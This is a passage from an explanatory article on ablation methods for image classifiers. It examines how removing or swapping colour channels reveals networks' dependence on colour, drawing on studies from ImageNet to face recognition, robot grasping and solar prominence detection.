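Statisticians face the same choice with tables of data. They often measure a variable's importance by shuffling its values among the cases, which can create impossible combinations, such as a two-metre-tall toddler, and force the model to extrapolate. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) concludes in its subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model". *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes restricting the changes so that the altered cases stay plausible.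 This still tests the original model, but it is hard to do with photographs because nobody has a full description of what makes an image plausible.

A later criticism is that ROAR can reward a map for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem according to which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Applied to importance maps, it reads

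I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where X is the image, Z stands for the network and the method that produced the map, A is the original map and Ã a processed copy, for example a blurred one. I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A blurred map can't reveal more about the network than the original did, so if blurring improves its ROAR score, the score must be measuring something else as well.

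They give an example with two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, where the label equals the first pixel. The map marks the first pixel as important half of the time and the second pixel the other half. If ROAR removes the marked pixel, the best possible new classifier is right 75% of the time. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, contains no information about the network. But it gets a better score, because removing that pixel leaves no information about the label and accuracy falls to 50%.

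The effect also appeared in real images. Across three datasets, blurring the maps lowered accuracy after retraining in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the differences were small. The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. On photographs of 200 bird species, the researchers removed 90% of each image at random and trained a new network. It classified 62% of images correctly when the removed pixels were scattered, but 5% when they formed one solid block. A missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels destroys far less than 90% of the information.

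### Training and testing in colour and in grey

Test-time and training-time ablations are more informative together than apart. The simplest way to combine them is to train one network on colour images and one on grey, then test both on both kinds. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Tested on colour | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on colour | 90% | 60% |
| Trained on grey | 80% | 87% |

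The 87% accuracy shows that grey images contain nearly all the information the task requires, so the loss of colour and any damage to other cues cannot have made the task itself much harder. This added difficulty accounts for at most 3 of the 30 points that the colour-trained network lost. The other 27 reflect what this network had learned. It may have depended on colour, or it may have learned the right outlines and textures but been unable to apply them to images with unfamiliar statistics. We cannot tell from these four figures which explanation is correct.

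The grey-trained network's 80% accuracy on colour images slightly supports the view that the colour-trained network relied on colour. A network trained only on grey images cannot depend on colour, so its fall from 87% to 80% must come from unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity may not have the same effect when the change is from colour to grey, so it would be wrong to subtract these 7 points from the colour-trained network's 27-point fall. Still, if the grey-trained network had fallen to 45%, there would be less reason to attribute the colour-trained network's losses to colour.

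If the grey-trained network in this invented example scored only 62% on grey images, the case that the colour-trained network relies on colour would be much stronger. Networks of this design would then need colour, or something lost along with it, to score far above 62%, and the colour-trained network scored 90% on colour images. If instead the colour-trained network scored 88% on grey images, it could manage without colour, though it might still use colour when available. A compromise is to train the original network a little further on altered images, as some researchers have done with blur. The network then stays closer to the original, but may still learn new cues.

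Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) produced a larger table of this kind for chest X-rays in *Mask of truth*. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, separately on each of five versions of the images: whole, without the lungs, with only the lungs, and the last two repeated with a rectangle in place of the lungs' exact outline. They tested each network on all five versions and scored it by the probability that it ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

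For fluid around the lungs, every network scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on images masked like its training images, including networks trained only on images without the lungs. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 conditions in images without the lungs. The rest of the image evidently contains cues that doctors do not use but that a newly trained network can learn.

The network trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where its scores for three of the five diseases were close to chance. Sourget and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned shortcuts. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, because lung-only images changed the network's internal activity more than images without lungs did. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, similarity to the activity for whole images was 0.76 for lung-only images and 0.90 for images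 without lungs. Showing a full rectangle around the lungs raised the scores considerably, either because the network may use structures beside the lungs or because the rectangles may resemble its training images more.

They also found an artefact in a second dataset, of eye photographs, where the task was to detect glaucoma from the optic disc. They took networks trained on images of the disc alone and slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only. The score rose to a perfect 1.0 because the size of the opening in the mask had become a cue.

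### When two cues can do the same job

A network can also use a cue without losing any accuracy when the cue disappears, as the rule "apple if it is red or round" did on grey fruit. Removing shape as well completes the picture, if a fruit whose colour or shape is missing counts as neither red nor round:

| Rule | Original | Colour removed | Shape removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
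| Shape only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Apple if red or round | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Removing colour alone or shape alone would suggest that the last rule uses neither. Only removing both shows that it needs one of them. If the drop in accuracy after joint removal is much larger than the sum of the separate drops, the network could probably use either cue when the other was missing. But removing two cues also makes an image less like the training images than removing one does, so part of the extra drop may again come from distribution shift. Researchers have since tested real networks on images with both shape and texture removed.

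Retraining has the same limitation. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set is removed, so they test several amounts of removal. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) derives this result for a dataset of two images, one in each category. As long as a single pixel differs enough between the two images, a retrained classifier can tell them apart, so accuracy falls only when every such pixel is removed.

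However, a network does not necessarily use every cue that would be sufficient. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, randomising the vehicles had no effect because the networks ignored them. We know this because randomising the digits alone reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. If the networks had also learned to use the vehicles, accuracy would have stayed high.

Whether a network ignores the harder cue depends on the data. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complex features keep some of their predictive power when the simple ones help with only some of the examples. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, once the better predictions outweigh the added complexity of the rule. They found this sequence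 on a partly artificial benchmark. An ablation result from a network trained on a small dataset may therefore not hold for one trained on a large dataset.

### Controls for an ablation study

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that a feature's importance only has meaning relative to the assumptions behind the measurement, such as what replaces the feature when it is absent. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. Image ablation studies need to report theirs with similar care, and most of the mistakes above are fairly easy to fix.

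Before testing a network, the experimenter should measure whether the alteration changed the intended property and how much it changed other properties. The heavy blur that left objects recognisable would fail this check if it was meant to remove content, however much it lowered accuracy.

Experimenters should apply the alteration at several strengths. A single strong setting may only show that the network fails on ruined images. A series shows where accuracy starts to fall, and a sudden collapse late in the series may mean that the alteration has removed the last of several redundant cues. Sourget and colleagues enlarged the mask over the lungs in the chest X-rays step by step. For most diseases, the steepest drop came only when the mask hid most of the image.

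A matched control alteration should disturb the image about as much as the ablation does, without removing the cue in question. A good example is the object mask cut into four pieces, which has the same area and colour as the original mask and lacks only its shape. Matching the share of altered pixels is not enough, as the results for the bird photographs showed (62% against 5%). Jiang and colleagues match alterations by how much category information each one destroys.

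Measuring the effect of an ablation also takes more than one trained network. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied in accuracy by several percentage points on pixelated images, so a two-point difference between one network and another could be chance. A retraining study needs several new networks for every condition.

Reporting accuracy for each category can reveal differences that an average hides. If removing colour lowers accuracy by 50 points in two categories out of ten and leaves the other eight unchanged, the average drop is only 10 points, but "the network relies slightly on colour" would not be an accurate description of any category. Listing the wrong answers also helps. Mistaking grey lemons for limes suggests that the network needed colour to tell them apart, while labelling lemons, buses and spaniels all as crossword puzzles suggests that something is wrong with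 the alteration.

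## How much do networks depend on colour?

Networks with the same design can differ widely in how much they depend on colour. Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on six datasets in natural colours and then tested it on grey versions of the test images. Accuracy fell by between 6 and 75 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

### Grey strawberries and blue strawberries

Of the six datasets, STL-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a shrunken version of ImageNet with 200 categories) have everyday categories such as animals and vehicles. The other three require finer distinctions, between 37 breeds of cats and dogs (Pets), 102 kinds of flower (Flowers) and 200 species of bird (CUB-200). The table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly when it started from random weights and when it had first trained on ImageNet. The permuted images have their colour channels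 swapped, so strawberries look blue.

| Dataset | Original | Grey | Permuted | Pretrained: original | Pretrained: grey | Pretrained: permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |
| Pets | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 61.4 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 47.5 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| CUB-200 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
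| Flowers | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |

Pretraining helped most where the dependence on colour was greatest. Relative accuracy on grey images rose from 0.18 to 0.67 for flowers and from 0.20 to 0.40 for birds, but stayed at 0.91 for STL-10. A network trained on only about 6,000 flower photographs can apparently classify flowers very well using little besides colour. Pretraining gives it filters for many shapes and textures, which it can still use when colour is removed.

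In the naming experiments that Singh and colleagues followed, people named objects fastest in their natural colours, more slowly in grey and slowest in the wrong colours. Making a strawberry grey removes the evidence from its colour, while making it blue also adds evidence for a wrong answer. Permuted images can therefore reveal a dependence on colour that grey images don't, as the swapped colours did for the rule "apple if it is red or round".

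On all six datasets, the network did worse on permuted images than on grey ones, by 4 to 16 points when it had started from random weights. Singh and colleagues conclude that wrong colours do more harm than missing ones. But the permuted images also differed more from the originals on their measure of distribution shift, and they acknowledge that this could explain the result. That measure compares the brightness values of one channel at a time, so it does not capture the most unusual property of a grey image, that all three channels are identical. It therefore remains unclear which alteration is less familiar to the network.

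Singh and colleagues also tested BagNet-9, a network that processes the image in patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ignores their arrangement. It did worse on grey images and worse still on images in the wrong colours, so colour affects the recognition of small details as well as whole objects. MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121 showed much the same pattern across datasets as ResNet-18. The researchers infer that dependence on colour is affected more by the task than by the architecture.

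### Colour distortions on ImageNet

Architecture does matter when the networks differ more in accuracy. For *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), De and Pedersen made fifteen colour-distorted versions of 49,101 ImageNet photographs and tested dozens of pretrained networks on them. On grey images, the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, fell from 56.7% to 32.6%. A ResNet fell from 78.3% to 67.4%, and EfficientNet-B7, a much larger and later network, fell from 84.8% to 79.7%. The three networks therefore kept 57%, 86% and 94% of their original accuracy. Within the EfficientNet family, larger versions generally lost less than smaller ones.

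These figures probably overstate the effect of colour a little, because of how De and Pedersen made the grey images. They set the saturation to zero in HSV, a scheme that describes a pixel by its hue, saturation and value. The value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue intensities. A strawberry pixel of (200, 30, 40) therefore becomes a grey of 200, compared with 82 under the usual brightness formula. Pure red becomes as bright as white, so a pure red cross on a white flag would vanish.

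Some of the other distortions left an image with a misleading colour. When De and Pedersen set the hue of every pixel to zero, which gives the picture a reddish tinge, the ResNet scored 67.6%, almost the same as in grey. But the networks' wrong answers tended to be categories such as meat market, pomegranate and red wine. With only the blue channel left, the ResNet scored 18.6% and assigned most images to underwater categories such as jellyfish or to dim night scenes. Removing two channels also darkens a picture, so colour alone cannot explain the whole drop. The wrong answers are still good evidence that the networks use an overall tint as a clue to the category.

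People cope better than networks with tinted images. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) reports that laying a primary colour over the images lowered median accuracy from 85.7% to 81.0% for people and from 76.2% to 38.1% for three networks. The networks' drop was not statistically significant, because there were only three of them and they varied a great deal.

### Do networks see edges without colour?

Le and Kayal (2020) showed in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single filter cannot respond to every edge regardless of its colours. Textbooks usually describe the first layer of a convolutional network as a set of edge detectors. If these detectors did respond to edges of any colour, changing an image's colours should do little damage.

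The differences in red, green and blue between the left and right halves of a small image patch can serve as the coordinates of a point. Patches of random noise have differences close to zero, so their points cluster around the origin. Edges have large differences, which may be positive or negative in any channel, so their points surround that cluster. A filter adds up weighted pixel values, so it can only divide the space with a flat plane, and no plane can separate the cluster from the points around it. For example, a filter that responds to red on the left and green on the right gives a negative sum when the colours change sides, and the network then sets that sum to zero.

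Two layers are enough to tell edges from noise. Le and Kayal trained tiny networks on this task, and after 1,000 updates a single unit was right 50% of the time, while a network with three filters in a first layer was right 99.9% of the time. In a VGG-16 trained on photographs, the best single unit in the second layer told edges of a given angle from noise with an accuracy of only 60–63%. The best units in the third layer reached 87–98%, although fewer than a fifth of the units Le and Kayal examined scored 75% or more. The test measures one unit at a time, so it would miss an edge that several units represent together.

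They then built a unit that ignores which colours meet at an edge:

o = Σ α_c |w · (p_c − p̄_c)| + b

Here p_c is the patch in channel c and p̄_c is its average, so only differences within the patch affect the result. The same weights w apply to all three channels, α_c sets how much each channel contributes, and b is a constant. Because absolute values are taken, the direction of the change does not matter. Le and Kayal put these units in the first layer of two networks and tested them on photographic negatives and on images with shifted colours. They also trained versions of the networks with colour-shifted images. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten training runs.

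| | CIFAR-10: original | Negative | Shifted | Tiny ImageNet: original | Negative | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 | 52.4 | 11.6 | 31.0 |
| Edge units | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 33.6 |
| Trained on shifted colours | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 19.7 | 46.7 |
| Both | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.4 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 41.2 |

The near-perfect results on negatives follow almost directly from the formula. A negative reverses every difference between pixels, and the absolute value removes the reversal. The shifted colours are a fairer test, and on those the edge units alone helped much less, raising accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by under 3 points. On original images, a network without access to absolute colours kept 94% of the standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84% on Tiny ImageNet, so networks can do much of the task from edges. The standard networks'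 collapse on negatives shows that they had learned to rely on colour and brightness.

### ImageNet without its colours in 2026

Removing colour still lowers an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy by about as much as it did in 2021. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) compared nine versions of ResNet-34 on grey images and on four kinds of image that lack more than colour: photographs with every pixel turned black or white, thin outlines made with a standard edge-finding program, silhouettes, and sketches from a separate dataset of drawings.

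Five of the networks learned partly or wholly from a "teacher", another network whose output probabilities they had to imitate. The teachers had trained on ordinary, grey or black-and-white images, or on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness. Another network trained on ordinary photographs and versions of them that keep an object's shape but replace its texture. Adversarial training uses images with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes, and noise training adds random speckle to images.

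| Training | Original | Grey | Sketch | Black-and-white | Edges | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 62.5 | 23.7 | 41.4 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary teacher | 74.7 | 63.0 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| Grey teacher | 74.6 | 69.5 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Black-and-white teacher | 64.8 | 56.2 | 23.5 | 45.5 | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| Event teacher and labels | 69.7 | 64.6 | 28.1 | 49.0 | 13.3 | 5.4 |
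| Event teacher only | 53.5 | 52.6 | 24.5 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 49.5 | 21.3 | 29.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 63.3 | 25.4 | 45.4 | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| Altered textures | 72.2 | 62.5 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 25.8 | 5.4 |

The adversarially trained network is 13 points less accurate than the standard one on grey images. It is already 8 points worse on the originals, but its relative accuracy is also lower (0.75 against 0.85). Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages the use of fine texture and so may push the network towards the remaining cues, including colour. This would also fit the results of rotating all the hues in an image, where the network averaged 50.6% over ten angles, compared with 61.8% for the standard network. They did not test the explanation directly, but a network made robust to one kind of change can evidently become more fragile to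 another.

The network with the grey teacher lost only 5 points on grey images and was slightly more accurate than the standard network on the originals, so a network can do well without colour and still be accurate on colour images. It did worse than the standard network on bare outlines, so it probably had not simply switched from colour to outline. The network that learned only from the event teacher lost less than 1 point on grey images, but its accuracy on the originals was 20 points below the standard network's. It looks the least dependent on colour by relative accuracy, but it still got fewer grey images right than the standard network.

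### Networks that never saw colour

Networks trained on greyscale images from the start lose little accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and Richmond (2018), in *Pre-training on Grayscale ImageNet Improves Medical Image Classification*, trained one Inception-V3 network on colour photographs and another on greyscale ones. When each was tested on its own kind of image, the colour network scored 73.72% and the greyscale network 73.23%.

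The difference between the networks varied by category. The grey network mistook some ice cream for chocolate sauce, while the colour network mistook many piers for suspension bridges. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the half-point difference in the average could be due to chance. *On the impact of greyscale imagenet pre-training for chest x-ray model transferability* later reported a similar result on other measures. In its tests on various altered images, ResNet-50s trained on grey ImageNet were on average about 4% more accurate than a colour-trained one.

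Colour matters more in small images. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 86.8% accuracy in colour and 84.3% in grey. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60.0% in colour and 55.3% in grey. A simple network without convolutions lost more, falling from 55.2% to 45.9% on CIFAR-10. Zhouluo used one random seed and reported the best test result from each run, which makes all the figures slightly too high.

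The CIFAR-100 result can be set beside that of Singh and colleagues, who used the same basic design and reached almost the same accuracy in colour:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Colour | Grey | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in colour, tested on both (Singh and colleagues) | 59.1% | 29.9% | 29.2 points |
| Trained and tested in the same form (Zhouluo) | 60.0% | 55.3% | 4.8 points |

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training settings, but a network trained on grey images can evidently recover most of the accuracy lost to greyscale. The 29-point drop therefore greatly overstates how much information colour adds. Grey photographs also preserve hints of the missing colours. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can identify an object's usual colour from a network's response to a grey image.

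For faces, colour makes almost no difference, whether it is removed only at testing or from the training images. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) gave a colour-trained face matcher the same pairs of photographs in colour and in grey. The matcher scores how similar two faces are, and its colour and grey scores had a correlation of about 0.97. They also trained networks of different depths entirely on grey faces and tested them on mainly colour photographs. The grey-trained ResNet-101 did as well as the colour-trained version, while the shallower ResNet-18 did slightly but consistently worse when trained on grey.

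Colour gave deep face recognition networks no advantage, even after Bhatta and colleagues removed black-and-white photographs from the training data and trained again. Such photographs could teach a network to ignore colour, and in three popular face datasets from the web, 34–60% of the people had at least one. The same person's skin colour varied widely between photographs, which makes it a poor guide to identity. When the researchers limited the first layer to one filter, it learned to convert the image to greyscale.

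### A robot that passes the test and picks up the wrong ball

Losing little accuracy in grey is probably desirable for a face matcher, but *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes a case in which it was a fault. The researchers studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm. Coloured spotlights could make such models fail completely. The usual remedy is to vary the colours during training, so they trained one version of a model, SmolVLA, on unaltered images and another on images with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness.

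The unaltered version and the version trained with varied colours were then tested in simulation on three sets of tasks. In grey, the unaltered version's success rate fell from 81.2% to 0%, from 89.4% to 10.0% and from 58.4% to 0%. The other version's success rate hardly changed. On the second set, which involves handling different objects, it succeeded 90.5% of the time in grey and 89.8% in colour.

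The first version's collapse does not prove that it needed colour to identify objects, since these tasks seldom require the robot to tell identical shapes apart by colour. Randomly chosen spotlights had already cut its success rate to between 8% and 22%, so it performed badly under almost any change of appearance. The second version had trained on pictures with saturation from zero to four times normal, which put grey images at the edge of its training range.

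In a test with a physical robot arm, SmolVLA was told which of two balls to pick up, a red one or a blue one of the same shape. Under normal light, it succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials after training on unaltered images and in 48.8% after training with varied colours. Watanabe and colleagues also report how many failures came from grasping the wrong colour. By that count, the model trained with varied colours succeeded 39 times, took the wrong ball 37 times and failed in some other way 4 times. It could still pick up a ball, but its choice between the two was no better than chance. The model trained on unaltered images took the wrong ball only twice.

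Training had rewarded SmolVLA for ignoring colour, because a random change of hue can turn a red ball blue while the instruction still says "red". Watanabe and colleagues therefore kept the hue fixed and varied only the other properties. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95.0% of trials and never took the wrong ball. Under a coloured spotlight, it still succeeded in 88.8%. The same change did little to help a second model, π0.5, which succeeded in only 51.3% of trials. π0.5 had chosen between the balls almost at random even when trained without colour changes, which the researchers attribute to its pretraining.

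Remaining accurate after an ablation can therefore be a defect. A high score on grey images means that a network can do that particular task without colour. This is useful for recognising faces but a problem for spotting diseased leaves, which De and Pedersen give as an example of a task that needs colour. To find out whether the network can still use colour, an experimenter has to give it a task that can't be solved without it.

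### Dataset, pretraining and augmentation

The dataset seems to have the largest effect on how much a network depends on colour, though it is less clear which property of the dataset is responsible. Singh and colleagues suggest the number of categories, because the networks that chose among 10 or 37 lost the least accuracy on grey images. But CIFAR-100 and Flowers have almost the same number of categories, and relative accuracy in grey was 0.51 on CIFAR-100 and 0.18 on Flowers. The size of the training set doesn't explain the difference either, since Flowers and CUB-200 are small, but so is STL-10. A likelier reason is that many flowers and birds differ from similar species mainly in colour, whereas a ship and a horse differ in almost every way. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that, with 16 broad categories, three networks lost an average of 4.8% of their accuracy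 on grey images and people lost 1.9%.

People rely on colour more for natural objects than for manufactured ones, and Singh and colleagues ask whether networks do too. The evidence so far is mixed. The ImageNet categories that Burgert and colleagues single out for unusually strong reliance on colour include ice cream and flowers, but also sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots. For most categories in their study (77.6%), networks relied more on texture than on colour.

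Pretraining on a large and varied dataset reduces the dependence on colour, as the flower results showed, but the pretrained network still lost 46 points on grey birds. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, may be less affected. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that CLIP's internal descriptions of an artwork and of its grey version have a similarity of about 0.90 out of 1. That measures only how much the description changes, and a small change could still be enough to switch CLIP's answer between two similar birds.

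Varying the colours during training reduces the dependence further, with little loss of accuracy on images in natural colours. With random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, the accuracy of Singh and colleagues' pretrained network rose from 64.8% to 78.8% on grey flowers and from 31.0% to 38.9% on grey birds, while its accuracy on birds in natural colours fell by about 2 points. When they also randomly permuted the colour channels and then finished the training in natural colours, the network scored 71.5% on original birds, 69.9% on permuted ones and 45.4% on grey ones. Permuting the colours therefore had little effect, but removing them still reduced accuracy by more than a third. Training on permuted images explains part of the difference. A permuted image also keeps every contrast between differently coloured feathers, and a network can use those contrasts without identifying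 the colours.

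## What do channel swaps and single-channel images reveal?

A network that does badly on grey images may have needed the differences between the channels, or it may have needed each channel's contents to arrive in the usual place. Swapping channels and copying one channel over the others help to separate these explanations, because the two alterations destroy different things. Take an orange-red pixel with a red value of 200, a green value of 50 and a blue value of 30:

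| Version | Pixel | Mean | Greyscale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (200, 50, 30) | 93 | 93 |
| Red and blue swapped | (30, 50, 200) | 93 | 61 |
| RRR | (200, 200, 200) | 200 | 200 |
| GGG | (50, 50, 50) | 50 | 50 |
| BBB | (30, 30, 30) | 30 | 30 |

The swap leaves the mean unchanged, but the greyscale value falls by a third because the formula gives blue much less weight than red. (The original's mean and greyscale value are both 93 by coincidence.) A swap can also reverse the greyscale contrast between two objects. Suppose the pixel belongs to a berry and the leaf behind it is (60, 100, 40). In greyscale, the berry is lighter than the leaf before the swap (93 against 81) and darker after it (61 against 78). The edge between them is still present in every channel.

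A network weights the channels too, but with weights it has learned. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be a first-layer filter's weights for the first, second and third channel positions. The filter then computes

- original: w₁R + w₂G + w₃B
- red and blue swapped: w₁B + w₂G + w₃R
- RRR: (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)R

A filter that subtracts green from red (w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, w₃ = 0) therefore gives zero everywhere on any replicated image. On the swapped image, it subtracts green from blue.

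Channel order matters to a network only because it has learned one particular order. Exchanging w₁ and w₃ in every first-layer filter would cancel the swap exactly, so a network trained on swapped images from the start should do as well as one trained on normal images. Consistent with this, *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) reports that permuting the channels in both the training and the test images made no significant difference.

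Networks can also learn nearly as well from one colour channel of an ordinary photograph as from all three. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), networks trained on a single channel of CIFAR-10 images lost only about 2% in accuracy. But a network trained on all three channels can fail badly when they are reordered. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) lists how many of a network's correct ImageNet answers stayed correct under two reorderings that move every channel. None did for French loaves or for two reddish-brown breeds of dog, the redbone and the Rhodesian ridgeback. For pizzas and oranges, the average was 1.4%.

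### The Sun in false colour

The solar study that Birch and colleagues published in May 2026 uses images of the Sun taken by NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory spacecraft in extreme ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of 304 ångströms (30.4 nanometres). Colour in these images adds no information beyond brightness, because the camera records one brightness value per pixel and software converts it into red, green and blue values with a fixed colour table.

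SunPy, an open-source library for solar data, takes its colours for this wavelength from a table called "Red Temperature". A similar table in the same code gives these values:

| Brightness | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 146 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 219 | 57 | 0 |
| 220 | 255 | 189 | 118 |

The green channel stays at zero up to a brightness of 120, and the blue channel up to 190. Prominences extend beyond the edge of the Sun's disk, where the image is mostly faint, so they appear mainly in the red channel.

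Birch and colleagues trained YOLOv5, a convolutional network that draws boxes around objects, on coloured images of this kind. The dataset contains 2,924 images with 9,236 labelled prominences. On the 292 test images, the detector found 75% of the labelled prominences, and 68% of its boxes were correct.

They then altered 15 randomly chosen test images, following the method of Singh and colleagues. Among the replicated images, only RRR produced any correct detections. GGG usually produced the most false detections of all the versions, including the original.

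The preprint's text mentions five permutations but lists only four. The fifth, GBR, appears in the published figure from Birch and colleagues. The letters in the table show which channel went into the first, second and third positions.

| Order | Position of red | Channel left in place | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBG | First | Red | Most |
| GRB | Second | Blue | Some |
| BRG | Second | None | Some |
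| BGR | Third | Green | Some |
| GBR | Third | None | Fewest |

Birch and colleagues infer that the detector works best when the first channel carries the most information and the second carries the next most. This explains why RBG did best, but it doesn't fit BGR, which still produced correct detections even though, like GBR, it puts the two weak channels first. They also point out that GBR leaves no channel in its usual place, but the same is true of BRG. Perhaps BGR did better than GBR because green stayed in the middle.

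### Is the detector biased towards red?

Birch and colleagues conclude that the detector relies mainly on features in the red channel. The failures on GGG and BBB are weak evidence of a bias because, as Birch and colleagues acknowledge, those images contain too little information to detect prominences. With the colour table above, every pixel with a brightness of 120 or less is black in GGG. An unbiased detector would fail on such images too. An experimenter would have to train a new detector on GGG images to find out whether the green channel contains enough information.

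The RRR images are grey, yet the detector still found prominences in them, so it did not always need the red tint.

The permutations are stronger evidence of a bias because they remove no information, so any drop in performance must come from what the detector learned about the channel positions. But the training images gave it little chance to learn anything else. Backpropagation does not change a weight whose input is zero, so the faint parts of the image update only the weights for the red position. BGR and GBR move the red channel, and the faint prominences in it, to the blue position, where the weights were trained almost entirely on the brightest parts of the Sun.

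This could explain the failures even if the detector doesn't prefer colour over shape. The red channel also contains the outlines and textures of the prominences, and colour depends entirely on brightness. "Biased towards red" therefore means that the detector has adapted to one colour table, and the experiment cannot show that it ignores shape.

Birch and colleagues had also varied the hue during training to make the detector less dependent on the colour table. This variation was probably much weaker than it sounds, so the detector's trouble with permuted channels is less surprising than it seems. Ultralytics' YOLOv5 code multiplies each pixel's hue by a random factor, between 0.5 and 1.5 at their setting. Hue is an angle, with pure red at 0°, so a pure red pixel stays red whatever the factor. The orange-red pixel (219, 57, 0) has a hue of about 16° and can move only between 8° and 23°.

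The robot's training could turn a red ball blue, but this procedure would leave most of a red Sun red or orange. Some pixels may be exceptions, because image compression can add a trace of blue to a red pixel. That puts its hue just below 360°, and multiplying the hue can then turn the pixel almost any colour. Still, the detector was probably trained on few images that resembled the permuted ones.

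The sample is also small. The test set averages 3.3 labelled prominences per image, so 15 images would contain about 49. Even if the detections were independent, a detection rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the complete lack of correct detections on GGG and BBB, but it could easily explain small differences between the permutations.

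The false detections are harder to interpret. They became more common in later images, and Birch and colleagues suggest that the camera's gradual deterioration caused this. But the dataset's labellers also marked fewer prominences in later images, so a box around a real prominence was more likely to count as false.

### Three informative channels

Birch and colleagues then rebuilt the input from the original brightness measurements, corrected for the camera's deterioration. The first channel of their composite images contains the ordinary grey image, the second a version processed to bring out fine structure, and the third the grey image with the Sun's disk blacked out. They also trained a third detector on images with the disk removed from all three channels.

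They compared the detectors by precision, recall and mean average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled prominences that it finds. A box is correct if its overlap with a labelled box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering the confidence required to draw a box usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. The score mAP@50 is the mean average precision over all categories, here only one, at the 50% overlap threshold.

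| Detector | Correct boxes | False boxes | Precision | Recall | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour table | 712 | 339 | 0.678 | 0.749 | 0.755 |
| Composite | 741 | 372 | 0.666 | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Composite, disk removed | 707 | 340 | 0.675 | 0.743 | 0.737 |

The detector with the suspected bias has the highest mAP@50, though the differences are small. The scores do not distinguish the detectors partly because people labelled the prominences on the coloured images. If a composite detector finds a prominence that is visible only after processing, it counts as a false detection.

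Birch and colleagues examined a sample of the false boxes and estimated that 74% of those from the composite detector and 80% of those from the detector without the disk contained real prominences. Counting these as correct raises precision to 0.913 and 0.935, respectively. They give no corrected figure for the colour-table detector, and some of its false boxes may also have contained real prominences, so the corrected scores do not show how much better the composite detectors are. In two of the examples they show, however, the colour-table detector mistook the printed date and time for a prominence.

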